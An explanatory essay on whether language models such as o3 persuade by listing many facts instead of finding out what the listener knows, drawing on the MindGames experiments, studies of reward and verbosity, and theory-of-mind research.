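# Telling a lot instead of persuading: verbosity, reward and the listener's missing knowledge in language models

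## What does it mean to tell a lot instead of persuading?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text after training on very large amounts of it. When researchers instruct one to change somebody's mind, it tends to state many facts and ask few questions about the person. Suppose two persuaders each want a parent to choose plan B from three plans for a school canteen. The first asks what she cares about, learns that it is the school's budget and that she has not seen the costs, and gives her two facts, that plan B saves money and that plan A does not. The second immediately tells her how each plan would affect the budget, the choice of dishes and animal welfare, which makes nine facts. Both may persuade her to choose plan B, but only the first has any idea why it worked. The second also risked losing her to plan C, because one of the nine facts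 could make that plan look better.

One of the topics in MindGames is a canteen of this kind. In the game, a persuader must get another player to pick a particular one of three proposals. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, play the persuader. They conjectured that o3 told its listeners so much because it may have learned in training that long, information-heavy messages bring reward, without understanding why it helps to find out what a listener knows and wants. The conjecture is one sentence in the paper's discussion section, and it uses several terms that are easy to confuse.

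### Length, facts and claims

Verbosity is the length of a text in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), regardless of content. A disclosure is one stated fact about the matter under discussion. In MindGames, it is one effect of one proposal, such as "Proposal A will increase development speed". Its counterpart is what Moore and colleagues call an appeal, a question about what the other player knows or values. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) call this count information density in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

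Both names are slightly misleading because neither measure is a rate per word. A persuader can raise either one by prolonging the conversation, without putting more into any one message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the number of claims per message as well as per conversation.

Two messages to the parent show how much these quantities can differ. The first has 43 words and one disclosure: "Having weighed this carefully, and knowing how strongly people feel about what children eat, I would ask you to look at it calmly and without hurry, because in the end it comes down to one simple thing: plan B costs the school less." The second has 16 words and four disclosures: "Plan B costs less, is kinder to animals and keeps every dish; plan A costs more." If the sender added that lentils contain protein and that cattle give off methane,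 a fact-checker would find two more claims, but a MindGames-style count would stay at four, because neither statement gives an effect of a plan.

In a transcript that Moore and colleagues publish, the listener is a scripted program that repeats back every disclosure it registers. o3 first writes 36 words on why proposal A is the best for AI policy, and the program repeats four effects. o3 then writes another 39 words about funding, momentum and backlash, and the program repeats the same four effects. The second message roughly doubles the total word count but adds no new fact, so it matters whether a researcher counts all disclosures or only distinct ones. For some of their checks, Moore and colleagues count only distinct disclosures and include average message length as a separate variable.

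Both lines of research use a language model to do the counting. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, label the messages, and a human rater checked 74 of them. The two agreed on whether a message disclosed anything in 89% of cases. In all eight disagreements, GPT-4o missed a disclosure that the rater saw, so the published counts are, if anything, too low. Hackenburg and colleagues also used GPT-4o to pick out claims, and asked two professional fact-checkers to count them independently in 198 messages. The human and machine counts correlated at 0.87. Neither study's count depends on whether the statements are true. In a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a model extracts the claims before a web search checks their accuracy, and a false claim adds as much to claim density as a true one.

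Answers with more content usually need more words, so researchers have to separate length from content to find out which one a judge responds to. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures bias towards longer answers separately from bias towards more informative ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a judge indifferent to length should call a tie. He added pairs in which the shorter answer is the longer one cut off partway, so a good judge should prefer the longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model rewrite a solution at two to three times its length with the same final answer. Because the prompt also includes a request for "additional context", the rewritten solutions may well contain new claims, and a judge that prefers them may not be responding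 to length alone.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure length against need. For each prompt they write the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score is max(0, L − B), where L is the length of its answer in characters and B is the length of the minimal one. Some prompts are too vague to answer, so the minimal answer is a question. For the single word "help", it is "What do you need help with?" A model that guesses at the problem and writes three paragraphs of advice gets a high verbosity score because it did not ask. In such cases, excess length and the missing question are the same fault. This is rarely true in persuasion, where a persuader can ask many questions and still talk too much.

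### What training leaves behind

In the conjecture, "reward" refers to a stage of training. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then adjust it so that people like its answers better, a step that Borisov and colleagues describe as now routine for chat assistants. The best-known version of this adjustment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, or another language model acting as judge, marks the better one.
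2. Developers fit a reward model to a large number of these marks. It is a separate model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a number, and the fitting pushes that number up for answers that judges preferred.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

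The usual formula for the reward model sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Preference training also includes methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the marked pairs.

A mark records which answer won but not why. If judges prefer complete answers, and complete answers tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of the marks from length. The language model it scores will then drift towards longer answers, even in conversations where completeness doesn't matter. Comparing single answers may also discourage questions, because a judge sees everything an answer tells, while the benefit of a question comes a turn later, once the listener has replied. Such comparisons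 could favour telling over asking even if the judges had no preference for long answers. Whether real preference data have these effects, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

Training is normally over by the time someone talks to the model. Its weights stay fixed during the conversation, it receives no score after a persuasive message, and it gains nothing when the parent agrees to plan B. In MindGames, o3 saw only the messages of the current game, so a win or a loss could not affect how it played the next one. Saying that o3 associates telling a lot with reward therefore means that training made such messages more probable, not that o3 seeks a reward while it writes.

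A reward model can also be used to choose replies during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) fitted one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener received the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection did not retrain the language model, so it is not an example of the process that the conjecture is about.

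### Sally's marble

The other half of the conjecture is that the model lacks "a causal understanding". The phrase comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to make sense of what others do in terms of what they believe and want. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1980s with a story about a girl named Sally, who puts her marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, somebody moves it to a box. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

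Sally will look in the basket, and there are at least two ways to reach that answer. One can reason that Sally wants her marble and believes it is still in the basket, so she will look there. Or one can apply the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, which gives the right answer without referring to her beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced MindGames, uses the story to make the point that a correct prediction does not reveal which way somebody reached it.

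Associative theory of mind predicts behaviour from cues and regularities. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, which somebody else can influence. The two can lead to different predictions. Suppose a friend phones Sally and tells her that the marble is now in the box. Under the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it, she should still go to the basket, but anyone who keeps track of her belief will expect her to go to the box. The causal view also suggests that telling her the marble is in the box would get her to look there. Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind", taken from the psychologists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman, for working out which change in another person's mind would produce a certain action and how to bring that change about. When the persuader does not yet know the other person's mind, planning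 includes deciding what to ask.

Experiments with children come closer to persuasion. In one that Moore and colleagues describe, a puppet refuses to pet a kitten because it thinks the kitten will scratch, and a child who knows that the kitten is both clean and friendly has to change the puppet's mind. Only the kitten's friendliness addresses the puppet's fear. A child who said both things would also succeed, without having considered which one mattered, so it is important that many of these experiments force a choice between a few options. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models, because a speaker who says everything will usually include the right thing.

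### The conjecture as its authors put it

Moore and colleagues first published their paper in February 2026. In discussing their third experiment, in which human listeners acted on their own opinions, they suggest as one possible explanation that the model "may have learned a heuristic association between verbosity ...". They trace this association to the training data and add that the model would lack a causal understanding of why finding out about the other person's mind is useful.

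The parenthesis combines two of the quantities that the canteen messages kept separate, length and information. Training that rewarded length would produce long messages that might hold few facts, while training that rewarded information would produce lists of facts that might be short. Either result would support the sentence as it stands. "Reward" is also vague. It most naturally refers to preference training, but the sentence doesn't specify a stage of training. In their general discussion, the same researchers write more broadly that both people and language models may exploit observed associations between strategies such as verbosity and the outcomes they want. A person can learn such an association from experience, without any reward model.

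The conjecture also contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is the length-reward explanation: the model tells a lot because training tied doing so to reward. The second is that the model doesn't understand why asking helps. This rules out the listener-model explanation, in which the model picks its facts by working out what this particular listener doesn't know and how each fact would change the listener's choice. A model could have a trained habit of giving long answers and still be able to work out what a listener needs to hear, so proof of the habit wouldn't show that the model lacks this ability.

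Moore and colleagues qualify this conjecture by noting that their game limits how much there is to disclose, compared with natural dialogue. The game has nine facts, three effects for each of three proposals, whereas a real argument about AI policy has no such limit. They then offer a second explanation, that the model may retrieve familiar arguments on the topic, such as stock arguments for action on AI policy, instead of fitting its points to the listener. They do not choose between the two explanations, and both could be true. Elsewhere they warn that this kind of behaviour does not identify a single mechanism, and they name other candidates, including limits on multi-step planning.

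The researchers' experiments could not establish whether a reward for length explains o3's behaviour. They used o3 through OpenAI's API, so they could see what it wrote but not how OpenAI had trained it, and they did not compare models with different training. They inferred the length-reward explanation from o3's behaviour and offer it as a possibility.

To judge whether models tell a lot instead of persuading, we need to know what they do when they must find out for themselves what a listener knows and wants, and whether they tell less, or tell something else, once they have that information. We also need to know whether judges and reward models favour length, facts or both, and whether training a model on their preferences makes it tell more and ask less. The tests should include listeners whom the wrong fact would put off, because if every additional fact is harmless, a speaker who says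 everything will do as well as one who understands the listener.

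## What happens when telling too much loses the game?

Moore and colleagues designed MindGames around a scripted program called the rational bot. Unlike most listeners, the bot changes its decision when it is told an unnecessary fact, and the researchers selected the games so that a persuader who tells it everything always loses.

Each game has a cover story, such as the future of ocean energy or the settlement of the Moon. Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the bot knows only five. The bot gives each attribute a value of +1 (like), −1 (dislike) or 0 (indifference). For every proposal, it multiplies each effect it knows by the attribute's value and adds up the results, counting unknown effects as zero. It chooses the proposal with the highest total, and in a tie it keeps the one it preferred first.

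In MindGames, the persuader gets eight messages of at most 300 characters each, and only the bot's choice after the eighth counts. The cap keeps anyone from winning or losing by sheer length, so telling a lot means stating many facts or repeating them.

The bot believes every effect it registers. It truthfully answers direct questions about what it knows and values, but volunteers nothing. Flattery, time pressure and appeals to authority don't change its totals. GPT-4o's labels determine what the bot takes in from each message, and the bot then makes its choice by arithmetic.

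In the Revealed condition, the persuader's screen lists the bot's five facts and its three values, so one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the Hidden condition, the screen omits this information, but the instructions warn the persuader that the other player may have any preferences, may not know everything about the proposals, and may change its mind when it learns more.

### A game worked through

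Suppose the topic is AI policy and the attributes are safety, development speed and public trust. The bot values each attribute at +1, and the persuader wants proposal A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Bot's total at the start | Bot's total with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (bot doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (bot doesn't know) | +1 (bot doesn't know) | 0 | 2 |
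| C | −1 (bot doesn't know) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The bot starts at C because the only benefit it has been told about is that C raises trust. If the persuader says that A increases speed, A and C tie at 1 and the bot stays with C. The persuader also has to mention that C reduces safety. That leaves A at 1 and both B and C at 0, so the bot moves to A. If the persuader also states B's effects on speed and trust, B reaches 2 and the bot moves to B. It then stays there because there is no more information to give it.

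The persuader can reveal the four missing facts in 16 combinations. Only one wins outright, the one that includes A's speed and C's safety but neither fact about B. Two more add a single fact about B to that pair, which leaves A and B tied at 1, so the result depends on the order in which the bot hears the facts. A bot that has already moved to A stays there, but one that hears about B and C first moves to B and stays there instead. The persuader loses with the other 13 combinations.

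In every game, the bot starts with one proposal the persuader doesn't want and would end with a different unwanted proposal if it knew everything, but two particular facts can move it to the persuader's proposal. Moore and colleagues used a constraint solver to find 10,000 sets of effects, values and missing facts that meet these conditions, then drew 100 of them at random. Each game needs a third proposal that becomes attractive to the bot when the persuader says too much.

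### How far random telling gets

A persuader who guesses one of three proposals is right a third of the time, but a third is far too high as an estimate of chance here. Moore and colleagues instead calculate how often somebody would win by picking facts at random, possibly picking the same one twice. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five change nothing. The chance of winning with n random facts is

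(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of never picking a harmful fact, since seven of the nine facts are safe on each draw. The bracket is the chance that both needed facts turn up, given that every draw came from the safe seven. It equals 1 minus the chance of missing each needed fact, plus the chance of missing both, which the subtraction counted twice.

Stating more facts makes the persuader more likely to include the needed pair, but also more likely to include a harmful fact. With two facts, the persuader nearly always misses at least one of the needed pair and wins about 2.5% of the time. With six, the persuader avoids both harmful facts in 22% of games and states the needed pair in 34% of those, which gives the maximum win rate of 7.5%. With twelve, the persuader states the needed pair in 70% of the games that avoid the harmful facts, but only 5% of games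 avoid them, so the win rate falls to 3.4%. Avoiding repetition hardly helps, since a persuader who states four or five different facts at random wins 7.9% of the time.

The formula slightly underestimates the chance of winning a game like the one in the table, because it treats any harmful fact as a loss, even when the result is a tie that the bot settles in A's favour. If those ties are counted as wins, stating six random facts one at a time would win that game at least 11.7% of the time. Moore and colleagues found that simulations agreed with their formula, so such ties may matter less across the full set of games. For their statistical tests against the bot, they set chance at a round 10%.

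But a persuader can do much better than chance without understanding the bot. Suppose it asks only which proposal the bot prefers, hears "C", and then states all six effects of A and C and none of B's. It wins the game in the table without knowing anything about what the bot values. The same trick succeeds in the worked examples in both MindGames papers, because the harmful facts in each concern the third proposal. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline "does not rule out simple non-PToM heuristics" (PToM is their abbreviation for planning theory of mind). A high score in Hidden would therefore be weaker evidence than they suggest elsewhere, where they treat above-chance performance in Hidden as the mark of understanding. A score at chance level is more informative, because it means the persuader has not even found this trick.

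### People and o3 against the bot

In the first experiment of their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues had o3 play about 200 games in each condition, spread over five cover stories. They compared it with 124 people from the 2025 study, who had played 202 Hidden and 199 Revealed games for an hourly wage plus a dollar per win. The last column of the table is only a rough guide because it applies the chance formula to the average number of facts each persuader stated.

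| Persuader and condition | Wins | Facts stated per game | Questions per game | Wins expected from as many random facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Hidden | 29% | 2.5 | 6.1 | 2–5% |
| People, Revealed | 22% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2–5% |
| o3, Hidden | 6% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7–8% |
| o3, Revealed | 65% | 4.0 | 3.3 | 7% |

Moore and colleagues preregistered the prediction that o3 would beat the 10% baseline in Hidden, but it scored 6%, about what it would have got by choosing five facts at random.

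When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it won 65% of its games, though it stated only about one fact fewer per game than without that information. It still told the bot twice as much as it needed to, but it usually included the right two facts and left out the harmful ones. Stating the same number of facts at random would have won about 7% of games. So o3 can choose facts to suit a listener if it is given a description of that listener. The number of facts stated is a poor guide to whether a persuader is choosing them, because the bot already knows five of the nine and repeating those does no harm.

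In Hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people. That was more than it asked in Revealed, where it already had the answers. It therefore struggled against the bot even though it did ask questions. People asked between two and three questions for every fact they stated, while o3 stated slightly more facts than it asked questions. Moore and colleagues describe o3's disclosures as "scattershot" and people's as "surgical".

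The timing of o3's questions may matter more than their number. o3 loses the published Hidden game in which it gets the same four effects repeated back to it twice. It asks whether more speed and more trust count as advantages only in its fourth message, after praising proposal A for both. The bot replies that it dislikes both, but in its next message o3 still argues that "Faster progress actually shortens the wild-west phase" and that more trust brings more scrutiny. In the sixth message, o3 asks how the bot feels about safety, but it has already stated there what all three proposals do to safety, so the answer comes too late to affect what it says.

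o3 learns that the bot dislikes safety too, so it now knows all three values, and it has two messages left. It claims that A's effect on safety is enormous ("think 10-point swing") and the other effects are small, although the game has no such sizes. It then calculates on this scale that A is by far the best choice. The bot registers no new fact from either message. Under the bot's rules, the effects that o3 lists at the end give A a score of −1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1, so a bot that knew everything would choose B.

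In a Hidden game that a person won, the player starts by asking the bot "what are you choosing" and "what do you like and dislike". The player then states four effects, all about the bot's favourite and the player's own proposal, without ever mentioning the third proposal, and the bot switches. The player may have reasoned about what the bot needed to hear, or may have used the trick of keeping quiet about the third option.

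Moore and colleagues divide the task into finding out what the listener knows and values, and computing which facts would change the listener's choice. On this reading, o3 is good at the computing, much better than people, but bad at the finding out. I think the results support this division better than they support the general claim that o3 has only an associative theory of mind. As Moore and colleagues point out, a player could win a Revealed game by matching the listed likes to the listed effects. But a player could also win by modelling the bot's choice, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two methods.

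### The earlier models

The 2025 study used older models. The main one was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Like o3, it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It won 78% of its games in Revealed, and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, won around 70%. GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which do not reason at length, won 20% or less. Reasoning at length therefore seems to let a model work out the right facts from a description of the listener. It gave no such advantage in Hidden, where all five models did about equally badly.

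It is not entirely clear how badly o1-preview did in Hidden, because Moore and colleagues give figures that disagree. They write that it scored 68 percentage points higher in Revealed, where it reached 78%, which implies 10% in Hidden. They also write that people scored 29% in Hidden, 11 points more than o1-preview, which implies 18%, and they later give its score as 20%. The reported tests mostly fit 18%. With about 200 games in each condition, a Hidden score of 18% would give a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 2.6 for the comparison with people and 11.1 for the comparison with Revealed. The reported values are 2.75 and 11.0, whereas a Hidden score of 10% would give about 4.6 and 11.9.

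The test against the 10% baseline found no significant difference, which is harder to reconcile with 36 wins in 200 games, a result that would ordinarily be significantly above 10%. Perhaps o1-preview's success varied between cover stories, which the test allowed for. The safest conclusion is that o1-preview won between 10% and 20% of its Hidden games and did not reliably beat the baseline.

o1-preview stated about 2.3 facts in its first message, and people stated about 0.5. People used that message to ask, on average, about one of the bot's values and 1.7 of the facts it might know, against 0.6 of each for o1-preview. The difference shows in what happened next. None of the people had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. o1-preview was as likely to have won after its first message as after its last, so the seven further messages brought it nothing.

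Telling too much caused only some of o1-preview's losses. Moore and colleagues use the term "sink state" for when the bot has learned enough to settle on its best proposal and no further message can change its choice. o1-preview reached this state about an eighth of the time in Hidden and almost never in Revealed. Since it lost at least 80% of its Hidden games, most of those losses must have had another cause, such as never stating one of the two needed facts. A model would still lose if it told the bot less without getting better at choosing what to say.

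Some of the wins look accidental too. In one published Hidden game, o1-preview argues for proposal A and concedes that C "does boost public trust". The bot dislikes public trust, so this concession puts A ahead. Three messages later, o1-preview writes that it understands how important public trust is to the bot, and the bot replies that it now prefers A. o1-preview doesn't ask which attributes matter to the bot until its seventh message, when it has already won the game.

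### Is the bot a fair listener?

People usually volunteer something about what they want, and language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who do. The rational bot doesn't volunteer this, and Moore and colleagues accept that the design may put a model that waits for such hints at a disadvantage. o3 did win far more often when human listeners took the bot's place. But when a message contains neither a fact nor a question, the bot's stock reply includes an offer to answer questions about what it knows or likes. Human persuaders with the same bot and the same instructions won almost five times as often as o3 did in Hidden.

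Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between predicting what another agent will do and adapting to that agent during an interaction. They found that many open models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners that followed extremely simple rules. This makes it less likely that o3's failure is a quirk of MindGames, but it doesn't show whether the same models would adapt better to a partner who behaved like a person.

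Errors in the message classifier could also have affected the results. In the human audit, GPT-4o's labels for questions matched the rater's in 95% of cases, but it missed eight of the 34 messages in which the rater saw a disclosure. The bot cannot take in a fact that GPT-4o misses, so a persuader could state a needed fact without benefit or a harmful one without penalty. However, a persuader that reads the replies can notice that the bot has not repeated a fact and state it again. More importantly, o3 won 65% of its Revealed games with the same classifier, so the errors could explain some lost games but are unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to 6%.

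The low human scores are harder to dismiss. Adults won only 29% of the time in Hidden, which is odd if it measures an ability they use every day. Even more oddly, seeing the bot's knowledge and values in Revealed did not help them, since their 22% win rate there is not significantly different from 29%. These averages include some people who never won and others who won every game they played. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions.

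The comparison also favours people because they played 3.2 games on average, while o3 started every game afresh. Some people began to win after their first game, presumably because they had learned how the bot works. Some won consistently, so the Hidden condition can be beaten. But the gap between 29% and 6% reflects practice as well as social understanding, and the human average is weak evidence of how well people understand one another. Comparing o3 with itself avoids these problems, because only the information on the screen changed.

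Even that comparison doesn't show why o3 failed to find out what it needed. It may have lacked understanding, but there are other possible reasons. o1-preview won much more often in a small set of games whose format listed questions among the possible moves, which suggests that it was capable of at least some of the missing behaviour.

### Newer models and the urge to tell

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have done well on related tasks. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game in which telling someone something loses points. The model reads a story about characters who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. It can then tell someone something or ask a question, either of which loses half a point, or pass and lose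 nothing. After that, one character has to name what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Telling a teammate who already knows the answer wastes half a point, and telling an opponent the truth gives the other team a point.

When the models had to act without reasoning first, those released before OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance. Their typical mistake was to tell when they should have passed. Without reasoning, some newer models still matched people at judging what another character knew, but none could reliably recognise when it lacked information itself and should ask a teammate. With reasoning, the best models made almost no mistakes on any of the tasks, and the largest improvement was in avoiding unnecessary telling. Ackerman's ten human players came from online groups about AI alignment, and he uses their scores only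 to show that the tasks are clear and feasible.

This looks like a habit of telling that a model can override when it can reason before answering. That cannot fully explain the MindGames result, because o3 reasons before it writes and still gave out facts indiscriminately in Hidden. Ackerman's stories contain everything a player needs to work out who knows what, whereas in Hidden the bot's values don't appear until the persuader asks for them.

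Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested models on a persuasion task that involves no talking. The model receives a goal, such as making Sally believe that her marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, and has to achieve it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. When the goal is a false belief, success depends, as in MindGames, on what the other party does not find out. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of these goals, more than the human participants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed just under half and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a third. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hotel and a military base. Slater and colleagues caution that models may be using shortcuts.

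Slater and colleagues regard MindGames as the work most similar to their own task. The characters in Slater's task go wherever the model sends them and have no preferences to discover, so the task is closer to Revealed, where o3 was already strong, than to Hidden. Ackerman's players sometimes have to ask for information, but they learn from the story who has the answer, and the question is always what the container holds. In Hidden, a persuader has to work out for itself that the bot's values and gaps in knowledge matter, and ask about them before sharing information.

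## Which explanations compete, and how do they differ?

o3 chose its facts well when it could see what the bot knew and valued, and did no better than chance when it had to ask. Several quite different kinds of speaker would produce that pattern. The length-reward and listener-model explanations are easiest to compare as rules for choosing the next message.

### Two rules for choosing a message

Under the length-reward explanation, training has left the model with a leaning that works like this score:

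score(m) = λ × I(m)

Here m is a possible message, I(m) is the amount of information in it, and λ is a positive number that measures how strongly training favoured information. If training favoured length, I(m) would count words instead of facts. The listener doesn't appear in the formula, so a speaker who follows it tells an expert as much as it tells a beginner. Such a speaker also has little reason to ask anything, because a question gives the listener almost no information.

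Under the listener-model explanation, the speaker considers all the states that the listener could be in. In MindGames, a state is a full list of what the bot knows and values. The speaker chooses the message with the highest value of

score(m) = Σₖ P(k | conversation) × U(m, k),

where P is the probability, given the conversation so far, that the listener is in state k, and U is how much the message would help if so. A question is useful because the answer changes the probabilities. Let B be the best score the speaker can expect without asking, and B(a) the best score it can expect after hearing answer a. The expected gain from asking is

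Σₐ P(a) × B(a) − B,

and the speaker asks when this gain exceeds the cost of the question.

Neither explanation requires the model to work through such sums. The rules describe how its messages would vary with the situation. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, use a formula of the second kind to study teaching. Their teacher sees the route that a learner took through a network of points-bearing nodes, and may reveal one link. The value of revealing link x is

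Σ P(T | route) × [V(T with x) − V(T)],

summed over every set of links T that the learner might know, where V is the number of points a learner with that knowledge can collect. The main rival in their study is a rule that scores a link by the points at its two ends. That rule resembles the length-reward score in one respect, since the learner's knowledge has no place in it.

### When is it worth asking?

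Suppose a listener lacks either fact 1 or fact 2, with equal probability, and the speaker doesn't know which. The payoff is 1 if the listener hears the missing fact. Each fact the speaker tells subtracts c from the payoff, and asking a question subtracts q. The c could represent the speaker's effort, the strain on the listener's patience or the risk that the fact backfires.

| What the speaker does | Value | c = 0, q = 0.1 | c = 0.2, q = 0.1 | c = 0.6, q = 0.1 |
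|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells one fact at random | ½ − c | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tells both facts | 1 − 2c | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Asks, then tells the missing fact | 1 − q − c | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Asking beats telling both facts only if q is below c. When c is above ½, telling both is worse than silence, and asking beats silence if q is below 1 − c.

When there is no penalty for telling, a speaker with a perfect model of the listener tells both facts, because asking a question could only add a penalty. A speaker trained with a reward for longer, more informative answers also tells both, so this behavior is not evidence for either explanation until telling is penalized. As the penalty for telling, c, rises, the speaker with a listener model starts to ask questions, while the speaker trained with the length reward keeps telling both facts.

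Asking becomes more attractive as the number of facts grows. If the listener lacks one of n facts, telling all of them is worth 1 − nc, where c is the penalty for each fact told. Asking which one is missing is better when the penalty for a question, q, is below (n − 1)c. With nine facts, asking is better even if q is almost eight times c.

A speaker can also find out what the listener knows by telling. One who states fact 1, watches the reaction and states fact 2 only if necessary will state one and a half facts on average, for an expected payoff of 1 − 1.5c. This beats telling both at once whenever c is above zero, and it beats asking unless q is below c/2. So with a listener who reacts, a speaker may ask very little and still learn a great deal. The MindGames bot's replies don't reveal what it knew, because it repeats back a fact whether or not the fact was new to it.

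In MindGames, stating a fact carries no direct penalty, but it risks making the third proposal attractive. With eight messages available, the speaker can easily spare one for a question, so the listener-model rule favours asking early. But a speaker could follow that rule and still flood the bot with facts if it took c to be close to zero. That estimate would suit most conversations, where an unnecessary fact is at worst boring, though the game's instructions did hint at the danger.

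### What the Revealed games demand

The length-reward rule alone can't explain o3's results, because o3 won far more Revealed games than a speaker that ignored the listener would have.

A mixture of the two rules does much better:

score(m) = λ × I(m) + Σₖ P(k | conversation) × U(m, k)

In Revealed, the bot's state is on the screen, so the speaker can tell which facts are needed, which are harmful and which make no difference. It includes the needed facts, leaves out the harmful ones and, because of λ, adds some that make no difference. That would explain why o3 stated four facts where two were enough. In Hidden, a speaker that hasn't asked anything has to spread its probabilities over many states. The second term then differs little from one message to another, so λ largely determines the choice, and the same speaker states many facts with little selection.

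In this form, Moore and colleagues' conjecture is consistent with their results, but the results don't require it. A speaker with λ = 0 that wrongly treated extra facts as harmless might behave in much the same way.

The listener-model explanation, by contrast, easily accounts for Revealed but needs an extra reason why o3 asked so late in Hidden. When people took over the bot's role, using values the researchers assigned to them, o3 asked 2.2 questions per game in Revealed and 0.4 in Hidden. It asked more in Revealed even though it had less to learn there, and an answer already on the screen has no value under the rule. Human persuaders also questioned the bot in Revealed, so this behavior isn't unique to machines. The count also includes questions about which proposal the listener currently prefers, which a persuader might sensibly ask in either condition.

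### Other reasons for telling too much

A speaker may understand the listener but fail to look ahead. In the example with two facts, a question at first brings only its penalty, q, and the benefit comes with the next message. A speaker that judges each message by its immediate effect will never ask, however small q is. It would flood the listener with facts even if it had no reward for length and knew exactly what each fact would do. This fits o1-preview, which gained nothing from its later messages.

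Moore and colleagues (2025) reported results that are hard to explain on this account. They had models play 20 Hidden games in each of four altered versions. In one version, the model had to choose at every turn, in a fixed format, between stating information and asking for it. o1-preview won 80% of those games, about as many as it won in Revealed. In another version it first saw a transcript of a successful game, and won 60%. It still had to ask, use the answers and work out which facts to state, so it could evidently carry out the plan once the format or an example had shown it that asking was an option. Twenty games is a small sample, but a model that normally wins 10–20% of the time would hardly ever win 16 of them by luck. A hint that it might want to ask about the other player's preferences also led o1-preview to ask about everything in more games, but didn't improve its results. The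 models that don't reason at length asked more in all four versions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often, because they also had trouble working out the right facts.

Poor record-keeping is an explanation similar to poor planning. If it is the problem, o3 must be failing to notice what information is still missing, because it handles information well when it can read it. A persuader also has just as many items to track in the Revealed condition, and the model can see the whole conversation as it writes.

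Besides their conjecture, Moore and colleagues suggest that models may be recalling familiar arguments, and their transcripts offer some support for this alternative. In a canteen game against a person, o3's messages included the claims that "too many choices lead kids to pick less healthy items" and that a longer menu means 15–20% more food waste. Neither claim is among the nine effects in the game, but both are the sort of thing people say about school meals. Because such remarks fall outside the game's effects, they don't add to the count of disclosed facts. Recall therefore explains the talk around o3's disclosures better than the disclosures themselves.

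This explanation fits the Revealed games poorly because the bot's values are arbitrary. In one game about education, the bot dislikes student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, so a stock speech on schools would not win it over. Two published o3 games about AI policy, which seem to involve the same three proposals, show the model changing its argument to suit the listener. In the Hidden game, o3 opens by praising proposal A for faster progress and greater public trust. In the Revealed game, where the bot evidently dislikes safety controls, o3 opens by praising A on the grounds that it "actually REDUCES safety/central control". o3 lost both games. It may well draw on familiar arguments and select among them.

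Habits suited to cooperative partners would explain the difference between the Hidden and Revealed conditions more directly. Moore and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers in ordinary conversation volunteer what is relevant. A model that learned from such speakers may be good at using what others offer and bad at finding out what they withhold. This would account for the Revealed results, because the screen supplies what a helpful partner would have said. Against people playing the bot's role, o3 won 51% of its Hidden games while asking almost nothing.

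But if the volunteered information had helped o3 choose better facts, those facts should have persuaded the bot too. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won 2% of those games if the bot had received the same disclosures. Part of the gap arises because the bot keeps its first favourite in a tie, which people didn't have to do. The rest must come from something that affects people but not the bot. Cooperative habits also don't explain why o3 disclosed so many facts, since a speaker waiting for hints could just as well say little.

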